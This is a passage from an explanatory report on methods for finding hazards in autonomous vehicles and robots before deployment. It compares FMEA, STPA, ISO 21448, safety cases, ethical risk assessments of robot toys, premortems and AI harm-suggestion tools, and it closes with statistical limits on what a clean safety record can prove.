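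A further problem is that a wealthy company whose robots replace people can face a much larger liability bill than those people would have, even if the robots are safer. Suppose that a driverless fleet causes 8 deaths where human drivers would have caused 20. Its operator may have to pay for all 8 and receives nothing for preventing the other 12. Human drivers often don't pay in full for the deaths they cause, because many American states require them to insure for only about $25,000 per injured person and few have the assets to pay much more. Passengers who switch to the fleet therefore save only part of that cost, which limits how much extra the operator can charge them to cover its own liability.

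The same firm can face too much liability for minor injuries and too little for a disaster. A company worth $100 million pays in full for the bruises and broken fingers its robots cause, and may give up a useful product because of them. But if a bad update made all its robots fail at once and caused $1 billion in harm, it would pay at most a tenth of the damage. Requiring the company to insure against such a failure would address this larger risk, if any insurer could work out what to charge. Lowering its liability for minor injuries would not.

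## Engineering methods for finding hazards before deployment

Before a manufacturer can design against a failure or an insurer can price it, someone has to describe it. Engineers have several methods for doing this before a machine is built. They use the older methods mostly to examine what happens when a part breaks. That would have done little to prevent the dragging in San Francisco, where Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. Newer methods also cover accidents in which every part works as its designers intended.

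### Starting from broken parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list a machine's components, ask how each could fail, and trace how that failure would affect the whole machine. For a robotaxi, the failures might include a cracked camera lens or a leaking brake line. The analysts score each failure, often from 1 to 5, for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect. They multiply these scores to get a "risk priority number", and engineers deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

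Multiplying the scores can rank a minor fault above a lethal one. A failure that would kill someone, but is very unlikely and fairly easy to detect, gets 5 × 1 × 2 = 10, while a minor fault with scores of 2, 3 and 3 gets 18. FMEA also considers only one cause at a time, as Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) note in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. An analyst could fill in a row for each of the five emergency cooling systems at Browns Ferry without mentioning the fire that disabled them all.

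Starting from failures has a bigger drawback for autonomous systems, which can do harm when nothing has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) collects several such cases. On NASA's Mars Polar Lander, the legs unfolded during the descent, and their sensors sent false signals of a landing. The software then shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground, as it was supposed to do after a landing. Investigators had to infer this because the lander sent back no data on its way down. On a ferry in Washington State, rental cars would not start on arrival because an anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off.

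An analyst who checked each part of the lander might have found nothing broken in the legs, sensors or software. Some analysts also count a wrong answer from software as a failure, which helps. But they still examine each part separately, and these losses came from how the parts worked together.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a stopped school bus

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind. It treats safety as a matter of control, in which software and people give commands to a machine, and an accident can happen when a command is wrong for the circumstances or a necessary one is not given. Engineers have applied STPA to aircraft brakes, self-driving cars and, in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a robot that helps with breast scans. A driverless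 car that meets a stopped school bus and asks a remote assistant about it, as the Waymo in Austin did, can illustrate the method's four steps.

The analysts begin by agreeing on the losses they want to prevent. Here these might be injury to people, damage to vehicles and long delays to traffic. They then name the hazards, which in STPA must describe the whole system and not its parts:

- H1: the car moves where children may be crossing to or from a school bus.
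- H2: the car stands where it blocks traffic or another vehicle could hit it.

Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards and leaving out causes such as "brake failure" at this stage, because naming one cause makes others easy to overlook. Analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety rule, so H1 becomes "the car must stay still while children may be crossing". H2 is needed because a car that never moved would otherwise satisfy every rule.

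In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. A table can hold the same content.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What it must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Brake, accelerate, steer | Sensors, maps, the assistant's answers | Whether a school bus is ahead with its signals on |
| Remote assistant | Answers to the car's questions | The car's question and pictures | The same, from a distance |
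| Operating company | Software releases, wording of questions, training and staffing | Incident reports, recordings, complaints | How often cars and assistants are wrong |

An analyst who drew only the car would have nowhere to record a wrong answer from the assistant.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four possibilities to check for each command: not giving it causes a hazard, giving it causes a hazard, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.

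| | Driving software holds the car still | Assistant answers "No", meaning no bus is signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The car drives on while children may be crossing (H1) | The car keeps waiting behind a parked bus (H2) |
| Given | The car stops on a railway crossing for a parked bus (H2) | The bus has its lights flashing, and the car drives on (H1) |
| Wrong time or order | The car stops only after it has passed the stop arm (H1) | The answer fitted the picture, but the bus has since switched its lights on (H1) |
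| Wrong duration | The car sets off while the stop arm is still out (H1) | Does not apply, since an answer has no duration |

Each entry includes the circumstances, because the same command can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. Analysts list an unsafe action even when a safeguard against it exists, since the safeguard may fail. Under that rule, Uber would have had to keep "the software does not brake for a person" on its list even though an operator sat ready to brake. A real analysis is much longer than this table. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) identified 27 unsafe control actions in a high-level analysis of a fully automated vehicle.

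Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen and how a safe command could fail to take effect. The assistant might wrongly answer "No" because glare hides the lights, other drivers are passing the bus, or a long queue of questions leaves little time to look. The wording might also combine two questions. Each scenario suggests a change. The company could ask separately about the bus and its signals, discard an answer if the scene has changed since the picture was taken, or keep the car still whenever its own sensors detect flashing red lights, whatever the assistant says.

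### What an analyst could have written beforehand

All of this is easy to write after the events in Austin. To guard against hindsight bias, one can ask what knowledge each entry requires and when an analyst could have had it.

| Entry | Knowledge needed | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|
| The car sets off while the stop arm is out | Traffic law | Before the first driverless ride |
| The assistant answers "No" while the lights are flashing | That cars ask assistants about school buses | When the company planned the question |
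| One question asks about both the bus and its signals | The wording | The same, but only inside the company |
| A feature for getting out of a bus's way drives the car past it | That the feature can move the car | When engineers designed the feature |
| New predictions mistake a waiting car for one that blocks the bus | How the August 2025 release behaved near buses | After tests of that release |

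Only the last entry depends on test results, and an analyst who had written the entry above it would have known what to test. The outdated answer in the earlier table is also some evidence that the method does more than redescribe known accidents, because that problem did not occur in Austin, where the bus already had its signals on when the car sent its question.

The table still makes STPA look better than it should, because the school bus example came from the news. An analyst in 2024 would have had to pick the school bus out of hundreds of road situations, although state traffic codes list many of them. A fairer test would give analysts the design of a system that later had an accident, without telling them about the accident. Leveson and Thomas report that in some such comparisons only STPA found the cause, but they refer readers to workshop presentations for the details.

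### How much each method finds

Leveson and Thomas also claim that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson invented the method, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method (STPA, FMEA or fault trees) for each system. The researchers counted safety requirements (rules the software must follow to avoid a hazard) rather than the hazards themselves.

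| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it found only about 10% more per minute. This contradicts the claim that STPA costs less, at least for beginners. The figures in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers added the three lists without removing overlaps. If so, the experiment can't show how many requirements one method found that another missed. Either way, it doesn't show what share of the real hazards any method caught, because "all requirements" means only those the students wrote down.

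Other comparisons found smaller differences. *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, by Sulaman et al., applied STPA to a car's collision avoidance system and found 14 inadequate commands or events in the first step. Sulaman and colleagues later applied FMEA to the same system and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. The results may have been similar partly because this FMEA was broader than usual, covering software defects and communication errors between parts as well as broken hardware, and partly because the two research teams overlapped.

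In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023) studied driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port, among trucks and people on foot. Three researchers used STPA, and a separate team of two used HAZOP, an older method in which analysts use prompts such as "more", "less", "early" and "late" to ask what would happen if something departed from the design. Both teams took about the same time and identified mostly similar scenarios. The main difference was that HAZOP assumes the design itself is safe, while STPA can cover harm caused by a system working exactly as its designers intended. This might have helped in the Cruise case, but the study did not count how many extra hazards STPA found this way.

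STPA may also miss hazards that come from machine learning. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that ordinary STPA found only part of what was found by DeepSTPA, an extended version that also examines how developers build and train the software. DeepSTPA took longer, and its inventors ran the comparison. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* reports that Sun and colleagues tried four methods, including STPA and FMEA, on automatic braking and found advantages and disadvantages in each. A company with time for two analyses would probably learn more from two different methods than from repeating one, though none of these studies measured that directly.

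### ISO 21448 and the scenarios nobody knows about

ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car meets a parked bus with its lights off | Low sun hides a bus's flashing lights |
| Unknown | Odd situations that the car would handle anyway | Until autumn 2025, a waiting car that Waymo's new software took to be blocking a bus |

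Developers first describe what an autonomous vehicle should do and where, then look for conditions that could make it behave dangerously. They can address a known hazard by improving the vehicle's design or restricting its use. For example, a car that stays in its depot during school hours won't meet a school bus hidden by glare on the morning run. Developers then test whether the change worked.

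Developers can shrink the unknown hazardous group only by finding the scenarios in it. They can search by analysis, including STPA, by driving in varied places and weather, and by simulating many random variations of a scene. The scenarios they find move to the known group, where developers can address them. To cover scenarios they miss, the standard limits the remaining risk and requires continued monitoring of vehicles in use.

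Testing finds common hazards first. Suppose a car has 20 common kinds of hazardous scenario, each occurring once every 100,000 miles, and 2,000 rare kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles. A million miles of testing would reveal practically all the common kinds and about 20 of the rare ones. If the developers fixed all of these, the car would meet hazardous scenarios 91% less often, but 98% of the kinds would remain. A fleet driving two million miles a week would meet one of the remaining kinds about 40 times a week, though most of these encounters need not hurt anyone. The developers could fairly report that they had removed 91% of the risk or that they had found 2% of the hazards.

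A new software release or a new city can also add to the unknown group, as Waymo discovered when it moved into places with heavier rain.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

A company can write a safety case to show that a machine is safe enough to use, which a list of hazards alone does not do. The safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. For example, the claim that a robotaxi will not pass a signalling school bus might be split into three: the car recognises such buses, it stays still once it has stopped, and a remote assistant can't overrule its sensors. The evidence could include track tests, replayed recordings and the STPA. The case should also state its assumptions, such as that assistants see a live picture.

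UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, was first published in 2020 and sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle must cover. It lists many topics and known pitfalls, and the company must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for driving. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

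The standard also requires the company to use safety performance indicators to monitor whether the claims in its safety case stay true after launch. Suppose the company claims that assistants wrongly dismiss a signalling bus at most once in 1,000 questions, and the assistants get 500 such questions a week. Reviewers who check the recordings should then find no more than about one error every two weeks. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more errors in one week would be at most 1.4%, so the company should investigate after such a week, before any child is hurt. An indicator that counted only collisions would have stayed at zero throughout Waymo's trouble with school buses.

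A safety case can go out of date. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of expert workshops, points out that a safety case is useful only in its intended context, including its assumptions about the surroundings and possible faults. Waymo published a description of its safety case method in 2023, over two years before it released the software that sent cars past school buses. Its engineers traced the fault after noticing a rise in such passes, which is roughly how an indicator should work, but by then most of the fleet had been running that software for weeks.

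### Robots with no fixed list of tasks

A robotaxi only drives, but developers are now building robots around general-purpose AI models so that an owner can ask in ordinary words for a meal, clean laundry or a repair. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual limits on force and collisions don't cover what such robots could do wrong. A robot might hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leave a blanket on a heater, or mix bleach with ammonia when told to clean the kitchen. Sinha and colleagues call it "infeasible" to list all the common-sense rules that would prevent such mistakes.

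The number of combinations to check for hazards grows quickly when objects interact. If a robot can do 20 things with each of 200 household objects in 10 situations, such as having an infant nearby, there are 40,000 combinations. At a minute each, one person working full time could review them in about four months. But safety often depends on a second object. A blanket, for example, can be dangerous near a heater. Including a second object raises the total to about eight million combinations, which would take one person about 66 years to review.

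STPA helps with part of this problem. The list of hazards can stay short, because "a person swallows something dangerous" covers blueberries, bleach and batteries. The problem returns in the third step, where the analysts must specify when "hand over the object" is unsafe. They could instead restrict the robot to tasks they have checked, as a robotaxi company limits where its cars drive, but the robot would then lose much of the versatility that buyers pay for.

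Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, recommend checking a robot's planned actions against physical limits while it works, because a filter that looks for harmful language can pass an innocent-sounding instruction that leads to a dangerous movement. Limits on speed and force apply to every task, including those nobody listed. They would have addressed the blows that Gruendel says he measured at Figure, but they would not prevent harm from a gentle action, such as handing over a blueberry. Sinha and colleagues also want training data to include failures, since most current collections record only successful attempts. They acknowledge that recording dangerous situations could put people at risk.

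### What the law requires before deployment

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a self-driving vehicle only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The government must also publish safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A company that gives false safety information, or withholds it, can commit a crime. The Act leaves the details of the safety evidence to regulations and doesn't name a method of hazard analysis. The full scheme does not yet oblige every operator to submit a hazard analysis, because the government has aimed to bring it into force in the second half of 2027.

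The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of a machine's intended use and of any reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a machine's behaviour will evolve after sale, the assessment must include the foreseeable hazards of that evolution. An outside body must examine some safety functions that rely on self-evolving machine learning. The directive that the regulation replaces already required a risk assessment. The regulation excludes cars and those household appliances that fall under other EU rules, so the maker of a home robot may first have to establish which law applies.

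UN Regulation No. 157, which the EU and Britain both apply, covers systems that keep a vehicle in its lane without the driver's supervision. It requires manufacturers to show the authorities a safety analysis, and suggests using FMEA, fault trees, STPA or a similar method.

The United States has no general equivalent. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well software drives. NHTSA collects crash reports and can order recalls, but only once the vehicles are on the road. California has required companies seeking a permit for driverless service to certify that they have tested their vehicles and consider them safe. In 2025, its DMV proposed requiring a safety case as well. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from "recognized" hazards, but this does little about hazards nobody has identified.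 Ordinary household robots do not need federal safety approval before they go on sale.

### Blind spots, completeness and paperwork

Analysts usually depend on the designers to explain how a machine works, and may work for the same company. They may never hear of something the designers have overlooked. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment knew cars well and still allowed for less than half of what was missing. STPA gives analysts questions to ask about every command, which should help, but they still have to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous.

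Two independent teams can estimate how much both have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, then:

estimated total = a × b / m

Suppose the teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 50, and the teams have found 46 of them, so about four are missing. But the formula assumes that the teams' omissions are unrelated. If both teams miss another 20 hazards for the same reason, the estimate is still 50, while the true total is 70. The two teams that studied the container carriers talked to each other at the start and published no counts, so nobody can apply the formula to their results.

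No method can prove that its list is complete. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that the four kinds of unsafe control action cover every case. That is plausible for any one command, since it is hard to think of a fifth way for a command to go wrong. But the claim doesn't extend to the diagram, the circumstances or the scenarios. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios so that reviewers can look for gaps. This makes omissions less likely, but some may remain.

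Analysts need to check what the diagram leaves out. Leveson and Thomas say that it normally omits physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire might spread. Those relationships mattered at Browns Ferry. Analysts who draw only one car and one assistant would also miss a queue like the one that formed in San Francisco when hundreds of cars needed help at once. To find this hazard, they would have to include the whole fleet, its shared software and its network connection.

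People can also complete safety paperwork without thinking carefully about the hazards. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He found that it had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Leveson, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), warns that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them. She would prefer that they try to show it is unsafe.

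Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but make them shorter, so that people would use them to manage risks. An assessor can also ask what an analysis changed. If an STPA of a robotaxi service led to no change in its software, its questions or its assistants' training, the design may already have been very good, but more likely the analysts wrote the document after the company had settled on the design.

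## Methods that ask people and language models to imagine harm

STPA begins with the losses that analysts agree to prevent. If they list only injury, damage and delay, they will miss the harm done by a robot that leaves a child lonely. They can add loneliness to the list only if somebody thinks of it. UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019), a white paper by British robotics researchers, describes several harms that can occur without a crash. A robot that behaves as if it had feelings may lead vulnerable people to depend on it. A stalker could use a driverless car's record of where its owner has been. Machines may also displace workers or make unfair decisions that nobody can examine or correct.

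Even a faultless hazard analysis of a machine can miss some of these harms, because they fall on people who would not appear in it. The white paper mentions quarries in Australia where most of the equipment operators were Aboriginal women. Driverless machinery therefore took jobs from one of the country's most disadvantaged groups, although the workers did receive retraining.

### A British standard and a robot teddy bear

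The British standard BS 8611, published as BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), extends risk assessment to such harms. It defines ethical harm as anything likely to damage people's mental well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is something that could lead to ethical harm, and ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The standard lists 20 hazards and suggests ways to reduce each one. Designers may ignore this guidance, but it covers hazards that other standards leave out. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, lists only safety hazards and does not apply to toys, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). A new edition of BS 8611, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), revised several parts to help users identify ethical risks.

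Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, tried the method on an imaginary teddy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, tells stories, answers questions through an online chatbot and crawls across the floor. It also has a childminder mode, which lets parents watch, listen and speak through it. The two researchers listed 13 hazards, rated how likely each was to cause harm, and proposed a change to the design. Nine of them were:

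| Hazard | What could happen | Likelihood | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Announce childminder mode and use the parents' own voices |
| Overtrust by the parents | They rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove childminder mode |
| Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and controls | High | Encryption and better passwords |
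| No data log | Nobody can work out what caused an accident | High | A secure log inside the bear |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Have the bear "need to sleep" |
| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Avoid phrases such as "I like you" |
| Battery overheating | The battery catches fire | Medium | Use a lower-risk type of battery |
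| Unsustainable materials | Making the bear harms the environment | Medium | Use sustainable fur and avoid plastic |
| Uncanny valley | An almost lifelike bear frightens the child | Low | Use a cartoon voice and hold early trials with children |

The other four were tripping over the bear, theft of personal data, and designs that are hard to repair or to recycle.

The most striking result is the removal of childminder mode. An engineer looking for malfunctions would have checked whether the camera and microphone worked, but parents might rely on them more if they worked well.

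The assessment is weaker where a change meant to reduce one hazard affects another. A bear that says it needs to sleep may limit playing time, but it also encourages the child to think of it as alive, which the entry on deception is meant to prevent. Winfield and Winkle do address the conflict between deleting personal data and keeping a log for investigators, suggesting that only the last few hours of data be stored, inside the bear. But their list has no entry for the chatbot giving a child dangerous advice, although answering the child's questions is one of its main functions.

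### A toy that children already own

*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) repeats the RoboTed table with the same hazards and ratings, then assesses Purrble, a toy that was already on sale. Purrble is a plush animal that helps children calm down. It vibrates like a racing heart, and the vibration slows when a child strokes it. The group found no privacy risks because the toy has no network connection and collects no data.

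The group listed 12 hazards, several of which came indirectly from the toy's purpose. A child who depends on Purrble to stay calm may become more anxious when its batteries die or her brother takes it. Other children may see it as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner. The group also worried that Purrble could disturb relationships at home, for example in foster families. Because so much depends on the family, it rated that risk low, medium and high at once, which gives a designer little to act on. It left the risk for a more thorough study.

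The assessors were the paper's 11 co-authors, who had experience in AI, ethics, psychology and the design of social robots. They included researchers working on Purrble, according to Horizon's web post about the exercise, *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*. These researchers knew how children used the toy but may also have wanted it to succeed. Winfield and colleagues advise design teams to consult a wide range of users rather than rely on their own judgement, but they do not report any children or parents among the assessors.

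They suggest washable fur, thicker padding over the battery pack and limits on playing time, but do not report whether the manufacturer adopted any of these changes. They also accept that a company might not earn an adequate return if it made every recommended change.

### Assuming that the project has failed

People about to launch a robot may find it awkward to ask what could go wrong because the question can sound disloyal. In a premortem, the team assumes the project has already failed, and members write down why. They then compare their reasons and decide what to change.

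Before its August 2025 software release, for example, Waymo could have told its staff to imagine that a city had just banned its cars from driving near schools, and to write down why. A software engineer might have written that the new predictions had interfered with an older feature. Someone who trained remote assistants might have written that an assistant had told a car to pass a school bus. Both would have been right, though these answers were invented with hindsight. If people write down their reasons before discussing them, a junior engineer's reason also gets onto the list before a manager can dismiss it.

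A premortem can make a team less confident in its robot without teaching the team anything about it. Support theory predicts that listing the causes of failure will make failure seem more likely, even if the list contains nothing new. A long list doesn't prove that the exercise worked either, because many of the reasons may be wrong. It is better to judge a premortem by whether it identifies a fault that the team can then confirm and fix.

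The method also depends on who takes part. Engineers will mostly think of engineering failures, and nobody on the quarry company's software team was likely to lose a job to the machine. Finding the time may also be difficult. UK-RAS Network notes that, in at least one contributor's experience, design reviews rarely leave time for this kind of reflection.

### Students in the place of patients and job applicants

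Consulting the people a system will affect should reveal harms that its designers overlook. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) describe a structured way to collect these people's views and test it on AI systems for disease diagnosis and hiring.

The researchers began with five kinds of bias, such as training data that leave out part of the population, or the use of a system in a setting it was not built for. They used GPT-4, a language model, to suggest who might be affected, and chose four roles for each system. For the diagnosis system, these were a patient, marginalised groups of patients, a developer and a healthcare institution. They then used ChatGPT to help write short scenarios that put the reader in one of these roles. After each scenario, respondents chose up to two harms from a fixed list. The summary table includes each harm that at least half of them chose, or the most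 popular one if none reached half.

The respondents were 251 students, mostly in science and engineering, at two European universities. They attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm before answering. ChatGPT also answered every question. Some of the students had presumably been patients or job applicants, but nobody consulted hospital managers or sought out members of marginalised groups, so the study shows what students think other people would suffer.

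Many of their answers were unsurprising. For harm to patients, damage to health and well-being was the top choice, or tied for it, under every kind of bias, with 47% to 80% choosing it. For harm to job applicants, lost opportunities was the most common answer. A less obvious answer was alienation, which 42% chose for patients when a system took over a role it was not designed for.

Tantalaki and colleagues then looked for harms that respondents linked to one kind of bias more than to the others. They found 23 such links among 205 combinations of role, bias and harm, but their threshold was loose enough for about ten to pass by chance. The third strongest link was between unrepresentative hiring data and "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer. Only about two respondents (12%) had chosen that harm. The researchers acknowledge that students sometimes picked violence when the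 scenario contained none, and they describe the results as exploratory.

The fixed list is a bigger limitation for finding unforeseen harms. Like the readers of a shortened fault tree, respondents saw only the harms already listed, and they could not add others. The researchers also left out harms to society as a whole, such as deeper inequality and environmental damage, because these are hard to trace to a single design decision. ECHO can indicate which known harms people associate with a known flaw, but open questions would be better for finding new harms.

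Consulting people also achieves little if the company can ignore what they say. Austin's school district told Waymo which hours were dangerous, and Waymo kept driving during those hours. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes extending the safety case so that a company must argue that no affected group could reasonably object to the system. Under that test, Waymo would have had to explain why the district's objection was unreasonable.

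### Tools that suggest harms

Other researchers have built software to suggest harms that a team might miss. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, summarise three earlier tools before presenting their own:

| Tool | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| AHA! | A description of how people will use an AI system | Examples of harm to different groups, written by a language model |
| BLIP | Online articles about digital technology | Summaries of undesirable consequences, sorted by type |
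| Farsight | The prompt that a developer is writing for a new application | Similar past incidents, with possible uses, affected people and harms that the developer can edit |

RiskLens searches a collection of 2,034 reported incidents for those most relevant to a new product. A user describes the product, and the language model GPT-4o sorts it into categories under eight headings, such as its technology, its users and where it will run. The software then gives each incident a score:

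score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉t + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident share a category and 0 otherwise, while *t* measures how similar their descriptions are. The β values are weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Of the eight headings, the type of technology has the largest weight (1.18) and the way of interacting with the user has the smallest (0.49). RiskLens shows the five incidents with the highest scores. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product and suggests precautions.

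To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that used only the similarity of the descriptions. GPT-4o judged which method's incidents were more relevant to 50 products, and chose those from RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). For a tool that sends marketing emails, RiskLens found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method found one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. The Alexa incident was of no use for assessing an email tool, but RoboTed's list was missing that kind of harm.

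GPT-4o had also rated the 50,000 pairs of products and incidents used to train RiskLens, which makes the 86% figure less impressive. The test partly measures how well the software had learned GPT-4o's preferences. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the answers. The resulting answers matched GPT-4o's 86% of the time, which is somewhat reassuring, though independent judges would have made the check more convincing.

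Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to plan a risk assessment, use RiskLens, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and confidence. One said that the first judgement was "just like a gut feeling", which the incident reports then helped to justify. But anyone who spends up to two hours on a plan is likely to think it has improved, and the study had no comparison group working without the software. Nobody independent rated the plans.

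The participants improved RiskLens by pointing out what it ignored, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 86% of comparisons before Tang and colleagues added 13 headings, and in 91% afterwards. But they also changed the criteria GPT-4o used, so the rise does not measure the benefit of the new headings.

### What incident reports leave out

An incident enters a database only if the harm has happened, someone has noticed it and someone has made it public. Suppose that robotaxis block a street 100 times a year and the press reports half of these cases, while 10,000 children become unhealthily dependent on a robot toy and one family in 10,000 tells a journalist. The database would contain 50 blocked streets and one dependent child, although the second harm is 100 times as common. Engineering analysis also tends to miss slow and private harms, so a team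 that used it together with incident databases could still overlook them.

New technology makes the gap wider. Autonomous software agents made up 1% of the products in the first RiskLens collection, which ended in October 2024, and 18% of those added by June 2026. A new kind of product has few predecessors that could have caused an incident. Because RiskLens gives most weight to shared technology, it may rank the few available matches too highly or return loosely related cases.

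Incidents from other fields can help people imagine harms. For a digital wallet, RiskLens suggested considering a leak of private conversations at the chatbot company Character AI, since both products hold sensitive data. But a database of AI incidents excludes most accidents caused by people. Before October 2023, Cruise would not have found a case of a car dragging a pedestrian in such a database, although human drivers had done this before.

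A language model probably has a similar bias, because it learns from what people have published. It can still combine familiar elements into a case that nobody has reported, such as a talking bear that passes on a dangerous dare. The team then judges whether the case is plausible.

### How a severe harm gets lost in a long list

The RoboTed table rates the likelihood of both a battery fire and unsustainable fur as "medium". Winfield and Winkle discuss severity in the text and remove childminder mode because of it, but the ratings don't include it. Sorting the table by rating would put the fire among eight medium entries, below the missing data log.

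Voting can hide a severe harm. Suppose 16 people each have a one in ten chance of naming a particular fatal accident. The chance that at least one of them will name it is 81%, which is a good reason to ask 16 people rather than one. But the chance that at least half will name it is only about one in 16,000, so a majority rule would almost certainly discard the warning. Tantalaki and colleagues keep the full count of votes beside their summary table because a rarely chosen harm may still be severe, but a busy manager may read only the summary.

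Language models can list possible harms faster than people can check them. A team that has time to examine only 20 of 200 listed harms, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of missing the one that could kill someone. The team could instead pick out every harm that might kill or permanently injure someone, however few people named it, and write down a reason before dismissing any of them. This takes longer, and an imaginative participant could fill the list with far-fetched disasters. The reasons for dismissing those can be short, and someone will still have read each one.

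### Whether the predictions came true

Neither the toy assessments nor the tests of ECHO and RiskLens checked whether the predicted harms later occurred. In the RiskLens test on products from the following 20 months, GPT-4o judged only whether past incidents were relevant to those products, and nobody checked whether the products went on to harm anyone. The toy assessments come closest to showing a changed decision, the removal of childminder mode, but the toy, RoboTed, was imaginary.

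Simply comparing predictions with later events would be misleading, because a team that foresees a harm may prevent it and so make its prediction look wrong. Researchers could instead randomly assign teams to use a method or work as usual, then compare the harm their products cause. If serious unforeseen harm followed 20% of launches and the method halved that rate, they would need about 200 teams in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference. Few companies launch that many products. A smaller trial could measure how often teams changed a design, although a change is not always an improvement.

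Testing a method on old products is cheaper. Researchers would give assessors the original design of a system that later caused harm, mixed with designs of systems that did not, and count both the harms they found and the false alarms. Researchers would have to exclude people who remember the accident and any language model trained on news reports about it, because a model that appears to predict the Cruise crash, for example, may only be reproducing those reports.

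## Whether to deploy before the harms are known

Even after a company has analysed its machine and asked people to imagine what could go wrong, its list of possible harms may be incomplete. The company can keep testing, launch at full scale, or put a few machines into service and watch them. The choice depends largely on what further testing could reveal and what would be lost by waiting.

### What a clean record proves

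Imagine a machine that has the same small chance *p* of a serious accident in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it covers *n* miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record can't show that *p* is zero, but it makes high values of *p* implausible. To find the highest plausible value, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

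When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

A household robot that has worked for 3,000 days without injuring anyone could still injure someone as often as once every 1,000 days. Statisticians call this rate the 95% upper bound, because a robot with a higher rate would have injured at least one person in more than 95% of such tests. At that rate, the 200,000 robots that the company Figure forecast would injure 200 people a day.

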